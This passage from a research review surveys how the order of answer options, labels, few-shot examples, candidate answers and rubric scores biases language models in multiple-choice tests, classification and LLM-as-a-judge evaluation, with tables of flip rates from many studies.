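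The clearest results came from Winogrande, a test with only two options per question. The Llama 2 chat models did badly on it, with accuracies between 44% and 49%, and often seemed to ignore the options' content:

| Model | Flips, letters reversed | Flips, order reversed | Flips, texts reversed under fixed letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
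| Llama 2 70B Chat | 96.3% | 20.1% | 100% |

The smallest model nearly always chose the same place, while the other two mostly chose the same letter, although all three look alike in the last column. Whether the bias is towards letters or places may therefore vary between models in the same family, and between tasks for a single model. On MMLU, the 13B model flipped about equally often in the two separate tests, at 38.9% and 39.2%.

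This design also has a weakness, because both separate tests show the letters backwards, from D to A, which is unusual and may confuse a model. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B Chat changed 55% of its answers when the letters were reversed and 50% when the order of the options was reversed, but only 43% when the texts moved under letters in their normal order. The backward letters may have caused some of the changes, although two biases that partly cancelled out would produce the same pattern. The backward letters matter less when the two separate tests are compared with each other, since both have them.

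### Tests on newer models

Evidence from 2026 suggests a larger role for place. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed models only the answer options from a Ukrainian qualifying test for judges, without the questions. On 400 of these items, the options were labelled with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely picked the first option, choosing it 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. If it had been avoiding the token A, the rate should have changed with the label. The labels did affect how often it chose the last option, which ranged from 31.0% of the time with digits to 47.7% with Cyrillic letters. The paper concludes that the bias on these items depends more on position than on the label.

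That conclusion is a little too strong, because all three sets of labels run in a familiar order. A model that avoids the first symbol of any series would behave just like one that avoids the first position. Ruling this out would require unordered or shuffled labels. The experiment does make it unlikely that the model is simply avoiding one particular token.

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) separates the effect of letters from that of order more fully, but only after training meant to reduce the bias. On JudgeBench, a test for model judges, consistency was 79.0% when only the labels changed and 45.5% when only the order changed. On PreferenceBench, another judging benchmark, the figures were close, at 62.8% and 66.9%, but consistency was 87.2% when labels and order changed together, as they had in training. These results reflect the bias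 that remained after training, so an untrained model might show a different balance.

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, also removed the letters, putting an identical dash before every option. They asked 13 open models to write out the full answer and used a second model to match it to the nearest option. The variance in accuracy across positions of the correct answer fell to about a third of its previous level, with little loss of accuracy. The format is promising for practical use, but it has the same problem as the 2023 removal test as a test of label bias, because the labels, the form of the answer and the scoring all changed together.

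A model can also pick up a preference for a letter from the examples in a single prompt. In most of their experiments, the worked examples had their correct answers at the same letter as the test question. Nowak and colleagues tested the effect of this on questions made of random words, where a model could otherwise only guess. With ordinary letters, some models chose the "correct" answer more than 95% of the time by following the examples.

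Results from the ordinary format cannot settle the dispute, because each letter always appears in its usual place. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* finds, in 41 model versions on 12 benchmarks, that when models change their answers, they tend to move towards the letters they generally prefer. But its estimate of that general preference includes any preference for the letters' places. Zheng and colleagues say that the estimate behind their correction, PriDe, has the same limitation. PriDe removes both preferences together.

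### Which letters models prefer

The favourite still differs from model to model. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, 19 models answered 8,128 items with the question hidden. The shares of their answers, in percent, include these:

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 59 | 29 | 10 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 21 | 31 | 43 |
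| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 20 | 30 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 32 | 29 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 | 24 | 27 | 27 | 22 |

The correct answer was A 29% of the time, and every model except Llama 3.1 8B picked A less often than that. Hiding the question makes such preferences look stronger than they would in ordinary use, because a model that cannot determine the answer has little else to base its choice on. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had weak preferences partly because they could often identify the correct answer from the options alone.

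Some models avoid D when the question is visible. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) built a test from Chilean teaching exams and ran some of their models on it four times, moving the correct answer to A, B, C and then D by swapping it with the option already there. Several models did worse when the answer was at D. They contrast this with a preference for A in the work of Zheng and colleagues, but the preference varied there too, and GPT-3.5 did worst with the answers at D. Lelièvre and colleagues point out that their design cannot separate the effect of the letter D from the effect of fourth place.

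Changing the number of options gives a rough indication of whether a model prefers a letter or a place, because the last place then gets a different letter. In *SCOPE* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku tended to choose options towards the end of the list with both four and five options, which suggests that place mattered. GPT-3.5 Turbo most often chose the first of four options but tended to choose the fourth or last of five. A fixed preference for one letter or one place does not explain that change. These are older models, but in 2026 Li and colleagues still found a pronounced bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters.

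### What this does to leaderboards

The ranking of models on a benchmark can depend on its format. Alzahrani and colleagues report that small changes to MMLU moved some of their 11 models by up to eight places. When every correct answer was at B, Llama 2 7B Chat rose from tenth to second. Replacing the letters with rare symbols, or scoring each option without showing the others, lowered Yi-6B from third to seventh or eighth.

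Their accuracies show an even larger jump, with Llama 2 7B going from last place to first when every correct answer was at A. It scored 66.4%, against 66.2% for Yi-34B, a model about five times its size. Of the 55 pairs of models, 15 changed order in that test, but only four did when the correct answers were at D. One awkward format may therefore change a ranking much more than another.

An ordinary random shuffle is a fairer test than these extreme cases, since no real leaderboard puts all its correct answers in one position. On the three-subject sample, shuffling moved Yi-6B from third to ninth and Llama 2 13B Chat from ninth to fifth, though some of the movement may be chance because the sample has so few questions. Other changes to the prompt had little effect. Leaving out the subject's name, or ending with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", changed no model's accuracy by more than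 1.4 points.

Spreading the correct answers evenly over the letters gives scores some protection from a model's preference for one letter or position. In the benchmark of Lelièvre and colleagues, where the answers were roughly balanced, the scores from the normal run were very close to the average over the four positions. An uneven answer key can raise the score of a model that favours one letter. With the question hidden, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the Ukrainian items, ahead of stronger models such as DeepSeek R1, but its habit of answering A would have been enough to score 28.7%.

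## Classification: the order of the categories and of the worked examples

A prompt for classifying text with a language model typically lists the categories, gives a few worked examples (texts with their correct labels) and ends with the text to be classified. The list of categories resembles the options of a multiple-choice question, except that it stays the same for every text and may be much longer. Changing the order of the worked examples can also change the label that the model assigns.

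### The order of the categories

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, tested category order on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each text they listed the categories in random order, asked for a label, then shuffled the list and asked again, always at temperature zero. These are the shares of texts whose label changed, for five of their seven datasets:

| Dataset | What the model labels | Categories | Labels changed |
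|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | Relation between two things named in a sentence | 42 | 87.9% |
| GoEmotions | Emotion in a Reddit comment | 28 | 69.3% |
| Banking77 | Purpose of a bank customer's message | 77 | 35.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Newsgroup that a document came from | 20 | 34.1% |
| MASSIVE | Purpose of a spoken request | 60 | 32.8% |

Wang, Cai and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to the difficulty of the task. The number of categories does not explain them, since the model changed its label much less often with 77 kinds of bank query than with the 42 kinds of relation in TACRED. On TACRED, the model was not much more consistent than a random guesser, which would change its label 98% of the time.

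When the label changed, the model tended to choose categories near the top of the list. Chain-of-thought prompting made almost no difference to this tendency. The paper reports that BERT, an older model trained separately for each task, never changed a label. That comparison means little, because this kind of classifier has a fixed output for each category and does not take the list as input.

*Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) notes in passing a gap in the case for primacy. The prompts numbered the categories, and "Label 1" always came first, so a preference for low numbers would look the same as a preference for early positions. The letters in multiple choice raise the same problem. The flip rates are valid under either explanation.

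He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, avoided this problem by giving the categories names instead of numbers. Their models labelled news reports using a 15-category codebook from political science. Under its rules, a prisoner who announces a hunger strike is threatening, one who stages it is protesting and one who ends it is yielding. Reversing the order of the entries changed 25.5% of the labels when the codebook had short definitions, and 21.2% when it also had examples and rules for difficult cases. With the longer codebook, the reversal barely changed accuracy, which was 61.9% before and 62.5% after. Chain-of-thought prompting did not make the labels more stable. The four models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and date from 2024 or earlier.

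### Worked examples as evidence

The worked examples are not candidates for the model to choose from. They are evidence about the task, and a reader who uses them to work out the rule that connects texts to labels should reach the same conclusion in any order. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If the examples are independent of one another once the rule is known, then

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(example 1 | rule) × … × P(example n | rule)

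and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) derives the same invariance for an ideal predictor and names two exceptions. Order can matter if someone chose the later examples in response to the earlier ones, or if the source of the examples drifts over the course of the prompt. Neither applies when an experimenter shuffles a fixed set. Real models are not ideal predictors of this kind, though. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found that they violate a condition that any predictor indifferent to order has to meet.

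### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, showed that GPT-3's accuracy could depend heavily on the order of its worked examples. They gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version four examples from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that are either positive or negative. Rearranging the examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. With only two examples, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

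Zhao and colleagues traced the instability to three biases, of which only recency concerns order:

- Majority-label bias is a preference for the label that most of the examples have. With a single example, the model often just repeated its label, which helps to explain why accuracy on DBPedia, a 14-way topic test, fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.
- Recency bias is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive examples and one negative, the model called nearly 90% of the reviews negative, so recency outweighed the majority.
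- Common-token bias is a preference for words that are frequent in the training text. On DBPedia, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the categories were equally common.

The model also showed recency bias on factual questions, where it had no list of labels to choose from. It gave the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than it should have, and the fourth example's answer 16.1 points more often.

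### Calibration with an empty input

The three biases mostly shifted all of the model's probabilities in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the shift by replacing the text with one that has no content, such as "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative, when an unbiased model would have split evenly. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input:

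corrected score = P(label | text) / P(label | "N/A")

Suppose a review gets 60% for positive and 40% for negative. The corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so its label changes to negative. The correction raises the threshold for calling a review positive from 50% to 61.8%. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for three empty inputs. With four examples, calibration raised the smaller GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%. On AG News, which has four news topics, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9%.

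However, calibration cannot remove order sensitivity in general. For a given prompt, it subtracts the same amount from every text's log-odds, here ln(0.618/0.382) = 0.48. If a new order makes some reviews look more positive and others less so, no single subtraction can undo both changes. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) calibrated GPT-2 under every order of the examples. Accuracy rose a good deal but still varied widely from order to order.

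The method has also done badly on later models. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tried it on Llama 3.1 8B without worked examples, and the average macro-F1, a score that gives every category equal weight, fell from 30.6 to 5.7 over eight datasets. On AG News, which has four equally common categories, it fell to 10.0, the score a classifier would get by putting every text in the same category. In 2021 the method had improved GPT-3's results on AG News, also without worked examples.

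### Searching for a good order

Lu and colleagues tested all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. On SST-2, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Across runs on that task that varied both the examples and their order, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 to 0.6 for the largest. But the largest model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points when it had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. In tests on GPT-2, adding more examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

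Good orders did not carry over from one model to another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% on the next size down. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and found a correlation of only 0.05 between the 2.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the larger model did almost equally well in every order on SST-2, so its ranking rests on small differences.

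The results also complicate the recency explanation. Lu and colleagues compared the six possible patterns of labels, such as two positives and then two negatives, and found no consistent ranking across models. If models simply favoured the last label, each pattern should affect all of them similarly. With the bad orders, the model gave nearly every text the same label.

This led to a way of choosing an order without any further labelled data. The model first writes new texts in the style of the examples. It then labels them under each candidate order, and the method computes the entropy of the labels:

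entropy = −Σ p(label) × ln p(label)

where p(label) is the share of the texts that received that label. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 0.69, and a 95–5 split has 0.20. Lu and colleagues kept the four orders with the highest entropy. For the largest GPT-2 on SST-2, mean accuracy rose from 66.8% over all orders to 81.8% over these four, against 86.1% for the four that were actually best. The average gain over 11 datasets was 13% in relative terms. The method assumes that the categories are about equally common, so it could pick a bad order for a task such as fraud detection, where nearly all the texts should get the same label. The model remains as sensitive to order as before, and a different model needs a new search.

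### Example order in later models

Swings of 40 points no longer seem typical. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and the commercial GPT-5 nano, using 8 to 28 worked examples. They put each of ten sets of examples in ten random orders. The standard deviation of accuracy across orders averaged 2.0 points, almost as much as the 2.3 points from changing the examples. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of ten orders would differ by about 6 points. Accuracy generally varied less with larger models, but GPT-5 nano's standard deviation across orders was above average, at 2.3 points. Some of its variation may be random, since each test had only 500 questions. As in 2021, a good order was specific to its setting, and the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than average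 on another.

The number of examples now seems to affect order sensitivity more than it did for GPT-2. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that shuffling the examples has less effect in very long prompts than in short ones. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) used Mistral 7B to detect illicit advertising, and the standard deviation of its F1 score across orders was 0.048 with eight examples and 0.006 with 64. When the model had to distinguish several kinds of advertising, the variation hardly fell. But *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that adding more examples with written-out reasoning made accuracy on reasoning tasks more dependent on the order of the examples.

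Random shuffles also understate how much a bad order can hurt performance, because they usually mix the labels. Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping the examples by label lowers performance even in long prompts. In *Seeing the Unseen*, putting the illicit examples last led the model to flag many more harmless texts. A user who pastes in examples from a spreadsheet sorted by label would create this arrangement by accident.

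Recency bias persists, but it may no longer show up in averages. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that reordering twelve examples did not change the average strength of a model's preference for the right answer. The components that process the examples were still biased towards the later ones, but other components counteracted this bias. Some small models still behave much as GPT-3 did. In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), a two-billion-parameter model labelling images copied the label of its only example 83% of the time.

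### Both orders on ten recent models

Few studies have tested category order on leading commercial models since 2023. The main one is by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, who had ten models rate 200 film reviews on a five-point scale, with 25 worked examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off. In one test they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative", and changed the labels of the examples to match. In another they kept the scale and reordered the examples. These are the flip rates for five of the models:

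| Model | Scale reversed | Examples reordered | Scale reversed, with sampling | Same prompt repeated, with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 18.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 30.5% | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5% | 33.0% | 18.5% | 6.0% |

The first two columns come from greedy decoding and the last two from sampling at a temperature of 0.7. In six of the ten models, reversing the scale with sampling on changed significantly more labels than repeating the prompt did. DeepSeek V4 Pro was not among them, and random variation could account for most of its label changes.

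These rates are far below the 88% that GPT-3.5 reached on TACRED, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Five grades of sentiment are much easier to choose among than 42 relations, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that cutting the grades to three or two greatly reduced both kinds of flip in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Reversing the scale also changes the meaning of the numbers as well as the order of the categories. People usually give a film they love a 5, but in the reversed prompt 5 means "very negative". When Wang, Zhou and colleagues removed the explanation of the scale and left Qwen3-8B to infer it from the examples, its flip rate rose by 49 points. This suggests that the model fell back on the usual meaning of the numbers, which may also have caused some of the flips in the table.

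The example-order figures do not have this problem, but they are higher than one random shuffle would produce. Wang, Zhou and colleagues counted a flip if the label changed in any of several orders, two of which grouped the examples by grade. The figures also include any random variation that remains under greedy decoding, which the study assumes to be zero.

Moving the whole block of examples often had a larger effect than changing the order of the examples within it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 26 points when the examples came after the review instead of before it. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) had already found that moving an unchanged block from the start of a prompt to the end could change almost half of a model's predictions, although the effect was weaker in larger models.

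Order can matter even more when a model processes many items together. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) varied the position of the items with the majority label within a batch. Every model it tested, including Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4, had scores that differed by at least 40 points between its best and worst arrangements. The models generally did best when the majority items came first, and often did worse than chance when those items were in the middle.

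## Comparing two answers and scoring against a rubric

A classifier chooses among the same categories for every text, but a judge that compares two answers gets new candidates each time. The usual procedure runs both orders and has five steps:

1. The software fills a template with the question, one answer under the name "Assistant A" and the other under "Assistant B".
2. The judge compares the answers in a few sentences and ends with a verdict, which is A, B or C for a tie.
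3. The software swaps the two answers, leaves everything else unchanged and asks again.
4. It translates the new verdict back to the original answers. If answer X was Assistant A before the swap, a vote for A after the swap is a vote against X. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) does the same with probabilities, so that a probability p for the answer now called A becomes 1 − p for X.
5. It combines the two verdicts, usually by declaring a winner only if the same answer won both times and a tie otherwise.

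The template and the rule for combining verdicts come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Researchers still use the rule. In *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026), for example, comparing two chatbots on 500 samples took 1,000 calls to the judge, two for each sample. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues also describe a method that needs only one call per pair, with the order picked at random. Over many pairs this gives both models the same advantage from position, but any single verdict may still depend on the order.

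### The first reports

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had ChatGPT and GPT-4 judge answers to 80 questions. The answers came from ChatGPT and two open models, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B. The prompt included an instruction not to let the order of the answers affect the judgement.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's wins when shown first | Vicuna's wins when shown second | Verdicts changed by the swap |
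|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |

When ChatGPT was the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on four questions out of five or on almost none, depending on the order of the answers. ChatGPT favoured the second answer, while GPT-4 favoured the first. Changing the order rarely changed GPT-4's verdicts on Alpaca, whose answers were clearly worse.

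Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published a similar test in the same year. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which gave them pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders:

| Judge | Same result in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
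| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

This was a hard test, because even people could not always tell the two answers apart. But if the verdicts had varied at random, the judges would have chosen the first and second answers about equally often, and they overwhelmingly chose the first. They could also recognise a tie when the answers were identical.

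Some of the bias was a preference for a name, like the label bias in multiple choice. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude v1 gave the same result in 56.2% of cases and favoured the second answer more often than the first. They conclude that it preferred the name "Assistant A". The other two judges' results changed little.

GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, favoured the second answer in the study by Wang, Li and colleagues and the first in the study by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. Wang, Li and colleagues asked for a score out of ten for each answer before the explanation, while Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked for the explanation and then a verdict. Asking for scores does not explain the difference by itself, because GPT-3.5 still favoured the first answer when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked for scores. The preference reversed when they added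 three worked examples of good judgements to their usual prompt, with GPT-3.5 favouring the second answer in 28.7% of cases and the first in 16.2%.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues are better known for finding that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (81%). Those figures exclude ties, and a GPT-4 verdict that changed with the order of the answers counted as a tie. The 85% therefore covers only cases in which GPT-4 chose the same answer in both orders. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, still slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (63%).

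### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges in over 150,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with answers from Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a software development benchmark, they compared the work of ten models with a human's. The table shows how many verdicts stayed the same after the two answers swapped places, and the preference-fairness score, which is negative if the judge favours the first answer and positive if it favours the second. Llama 4 Scout was not one of the 15, and its results come from a supplementary test.

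| Judge | MT-Bench: verdicts kept | MT-Bench: preference | DevBench: verdicts kept | DevBench: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | +0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | +0.01 | 76% | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | +0.05 | 12% | +0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | +0.06 | 76% | −0.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | +0.23 | 84% | +0.03 |
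| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | +0.18 | 23% | +0.75 |

A judge's results on one benchmark poorly predicted its results on the other. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench, but on DevBench GPT-4 favoured the first answer and Claude the second. The most extreme case was Llama 4 Scout, which did about as well as Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench but chose the second answer nearly every time on DevBench. Its repetition stability there was 0.98, so chance cannot explain this. Some of the difference between the benchmarks may come from the answer format, since only one allowed ties, but the paper is inconsistent about which one allowed them.

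Even the wording of the question can change the direction of the bias. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), a model judge compared pairs of responses on features such as the use of technical terms. It strongly preferred A or B even after the responses were swapped, and which one it preferred depended on the feature and on how the question described it.

Shi and colleagues also gave four judges lists of three answers and asked them to pick the best answer in each list. They used three orders, so that each answer appeared once in each position, and counted a judge as consistent only if it picked the same winner all three times. Consistency on MT-Bench fell from 0.70 with pairs to 0.34 with lists for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 0.82 to 0.67 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 0.76 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and from 0.62 to 0.55 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

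Some of this drop comes from the stricter test. A judge that consistently picked the same answer in 40% of cases and picked at random in the rest would score 0.70 with pairs but only 0.47 with lists of three. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell well below that, so longer lists probably did make it less reliable. The evidence that a third candidate made the other three judges less reliable is weak. All four results for lists of three also rest on only nine candidate models.

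In a regression by Shi and colleagues, the lengths of the question, the answers and the whole prompt added almost nothing to predictions of a judge's consistency and the direction of its preference. The factors that helped were the identity of the judge, the task, the models that wrote the answers and the difference in quality between the answers. This is a correlation across existing answers. Shi and colleagues did not run the more direct test of lengthening the answers while keeping their quality the same.

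### Judges from 2024 to 2026

Norman and colleagues tested more recent models, collecting about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges, the newest released in March 2026. They ran all the judges at temperature zero. They also switched off built-in reasoning where they could, so that the judges would be comparable and would not run out of space before giving a verdict. The results are therefore limited evidence of how reasoning models judge when they are free to reason.

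Among seven judges that were also tested for consistency, position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. For test-retest reliability, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The last column is an estimate, calculated by doubling the average share of runs that differed from a judge's majority verdict.

| Judge | Position bias | Test-retest reliability | Verdicts changed by a swap | Verdicts changed by a repeat (estimate) |
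|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.889 | 13.7% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.916 | 8.8% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 1% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study but also had the largest bias, a combination that Norman and colleagues call the consistency–bias paradox. It almost never changed its verdict when it judged the same comparison again, but it changed nearly one in five verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

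Ties may have inflated many of the bias figures, not just the one for Llama 3.3 70B. For nine of the 17 judges with both figures, including the last five in the table, the bias is more than half the flip rate, which would be impossible if the judges had to pick a winner. Some of the ranking may therefore reflect how readily each judge calls a tie. DeepSeek V3.2 looks like an example, since swapping the answers changed its verdicts no more often than repeating the comparison did.

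The last two columns are a better guide, and suggest that order strongly affected Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a smaller effect on GPT-5.4, and had little or no measurable effect on Claude Opus 4.6. The judges differed more on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Swapping the answers changed 38.0% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 36.7% of Qwen 3 8B's, but only 2.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 2.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

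Different reasoning settings complicate a comparison that Norman and colleagues emphasise, between Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125). Flash could not reason at all, while both Gemini Pro models could use up to 128 tokens for reasoning. The gap may come from the models' size, their training or those 128 tokens. Norman and colleagues also list no setting that limited reasoning in GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7.

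### Scoring one answer with a list of scores

Showing the judge one answer at a time removes the order of the answers, but it may introduce another order, that of the scores in the rubric. Many scoring prompts include a rubric that describes what each score means, from "Score 1" to "Score 5", so the judge picks one item from a list, as in a multiple-choice question. A prompt that only asks for a rating from 1 to 10, like the one Zheng, Chiang and colleagues used for single answers, has no such list.

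Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, rearranged the rubric for five judges on four datasets. They kept each description with its number and listed the scores from 5 down to 1 or in random order. Between 19% and 46% of the judges' scores changed, depending on the judge, the dataset and the new order. GPT-4o was among the steadier judges and Qwen3-8B was the least steady. Most changes were small. On one dataset, reversing the rubric changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores, by an average of 1.2 points.

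These figures probably overstate the effect of order, because Li, Dou and colleagues did not check how often scores changed when the prompt stayed the same. They set the temperature to zero, but this does not guarantee identical scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, ran this check on seven newer judges, also at temperature zero. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, 14% of GPT-5.4's scores and 20% of GPT-5-mini's changed when the same prompt was repeated. Other small changes to a prompt can have similar effects to changing the order. When Li, Dou and colleagues replaced the numbers with letter grades without changing the order, 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores changed.

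Kim and colleagues used their repeats as a baseline for a related experiment, in which they reversed the scale so that 1, rather than 5, meant "excellent". After conversion to the same scale, the reversal changed 18% of GPT-5.4's scores on SummEval and 19% of Gemma 4 31B's. Repeats alone changed 14% of GPT-5.4's scores but only 2% of Gemma's, so Gemma was more sensitive to the reversal. Across all seven judges and five benchmarks, the reversal changed noticeably more scores than a repeat did in 30 of 35 cases. The experiment mainly tests the effect of changing what the numbers mean, as did the reversed sentiment scale in the classification study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. In at least one benchmark, it also changed the order of the descriptions, because they moved while the numbers stayed in place.

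Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found a better way to isolate the effect of place. It is not enough to count how often a judge picks the last score on the list, because that is normally a 5 and many answers deserve a 5. They therefore showed each answer with the rubric in ten different orders, chosen so that every score appeared exactly twice in every place. Whatever scores the answers deserve, a judge that ignores place should then pick from each of the five places 20% of the time. Random variation would not favour any place either. These are the results for their six judges on SummEval:

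| Judge | Chose the first score listed | Chose the last score listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

On all four datasets in the study, GPT-OSS-20B tended to choose scores at the top of the list and Gemma 3 27B those at the bottom. GPT-OSS-120B showed hardly any position bias. Each number appeared equally often in each position, so a bias towards a particular number, such as 4, cannot explain these results. This design separates the effect of the label from the effect of its position more cleanly than most of the multiple-choice experiments do.

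The rubric's list layout did not cause the bias, which grew by about a fifth when Xu and colleagues wrote the same descriptions as running prose. The bias also varied with the number of scores. For most judges it was weakest with three or five scores and stronger with two or nine. For Gemma 3 27B it roughly doubled between five scores and nine. All six judges are open models of moderate size, so these results may not hold for the leading commercial models.

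### The order of the criteria

Some prompts ask for several scores at once, such as one for coherence and one for relevance. Xu and colleagues rearranged the criteria in prompts of this kind. The prompts gave a range of possible scores instead of listing and describing each one. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the average score depended on the criterion's position in the list.

A criterion's position in the prompt could have a large effect on its score. On SummEval, Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one criterion differed by 0.80 points, on a five-point scale, between the positions where it scored highest and lowest. When the same model judged short stories, it rated engagement 0.52 points above its usual average if engagement came first in the list and 0.25 points below if it came fourth. The average difference between the highest and lowest positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53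 points, depending on the judge and the dataset. Engagement scores from two studies may therefore be hard to compare if their prompts listed the criteria in different orders, even if the judge and the definitions were the same.

### From scores to selection and training

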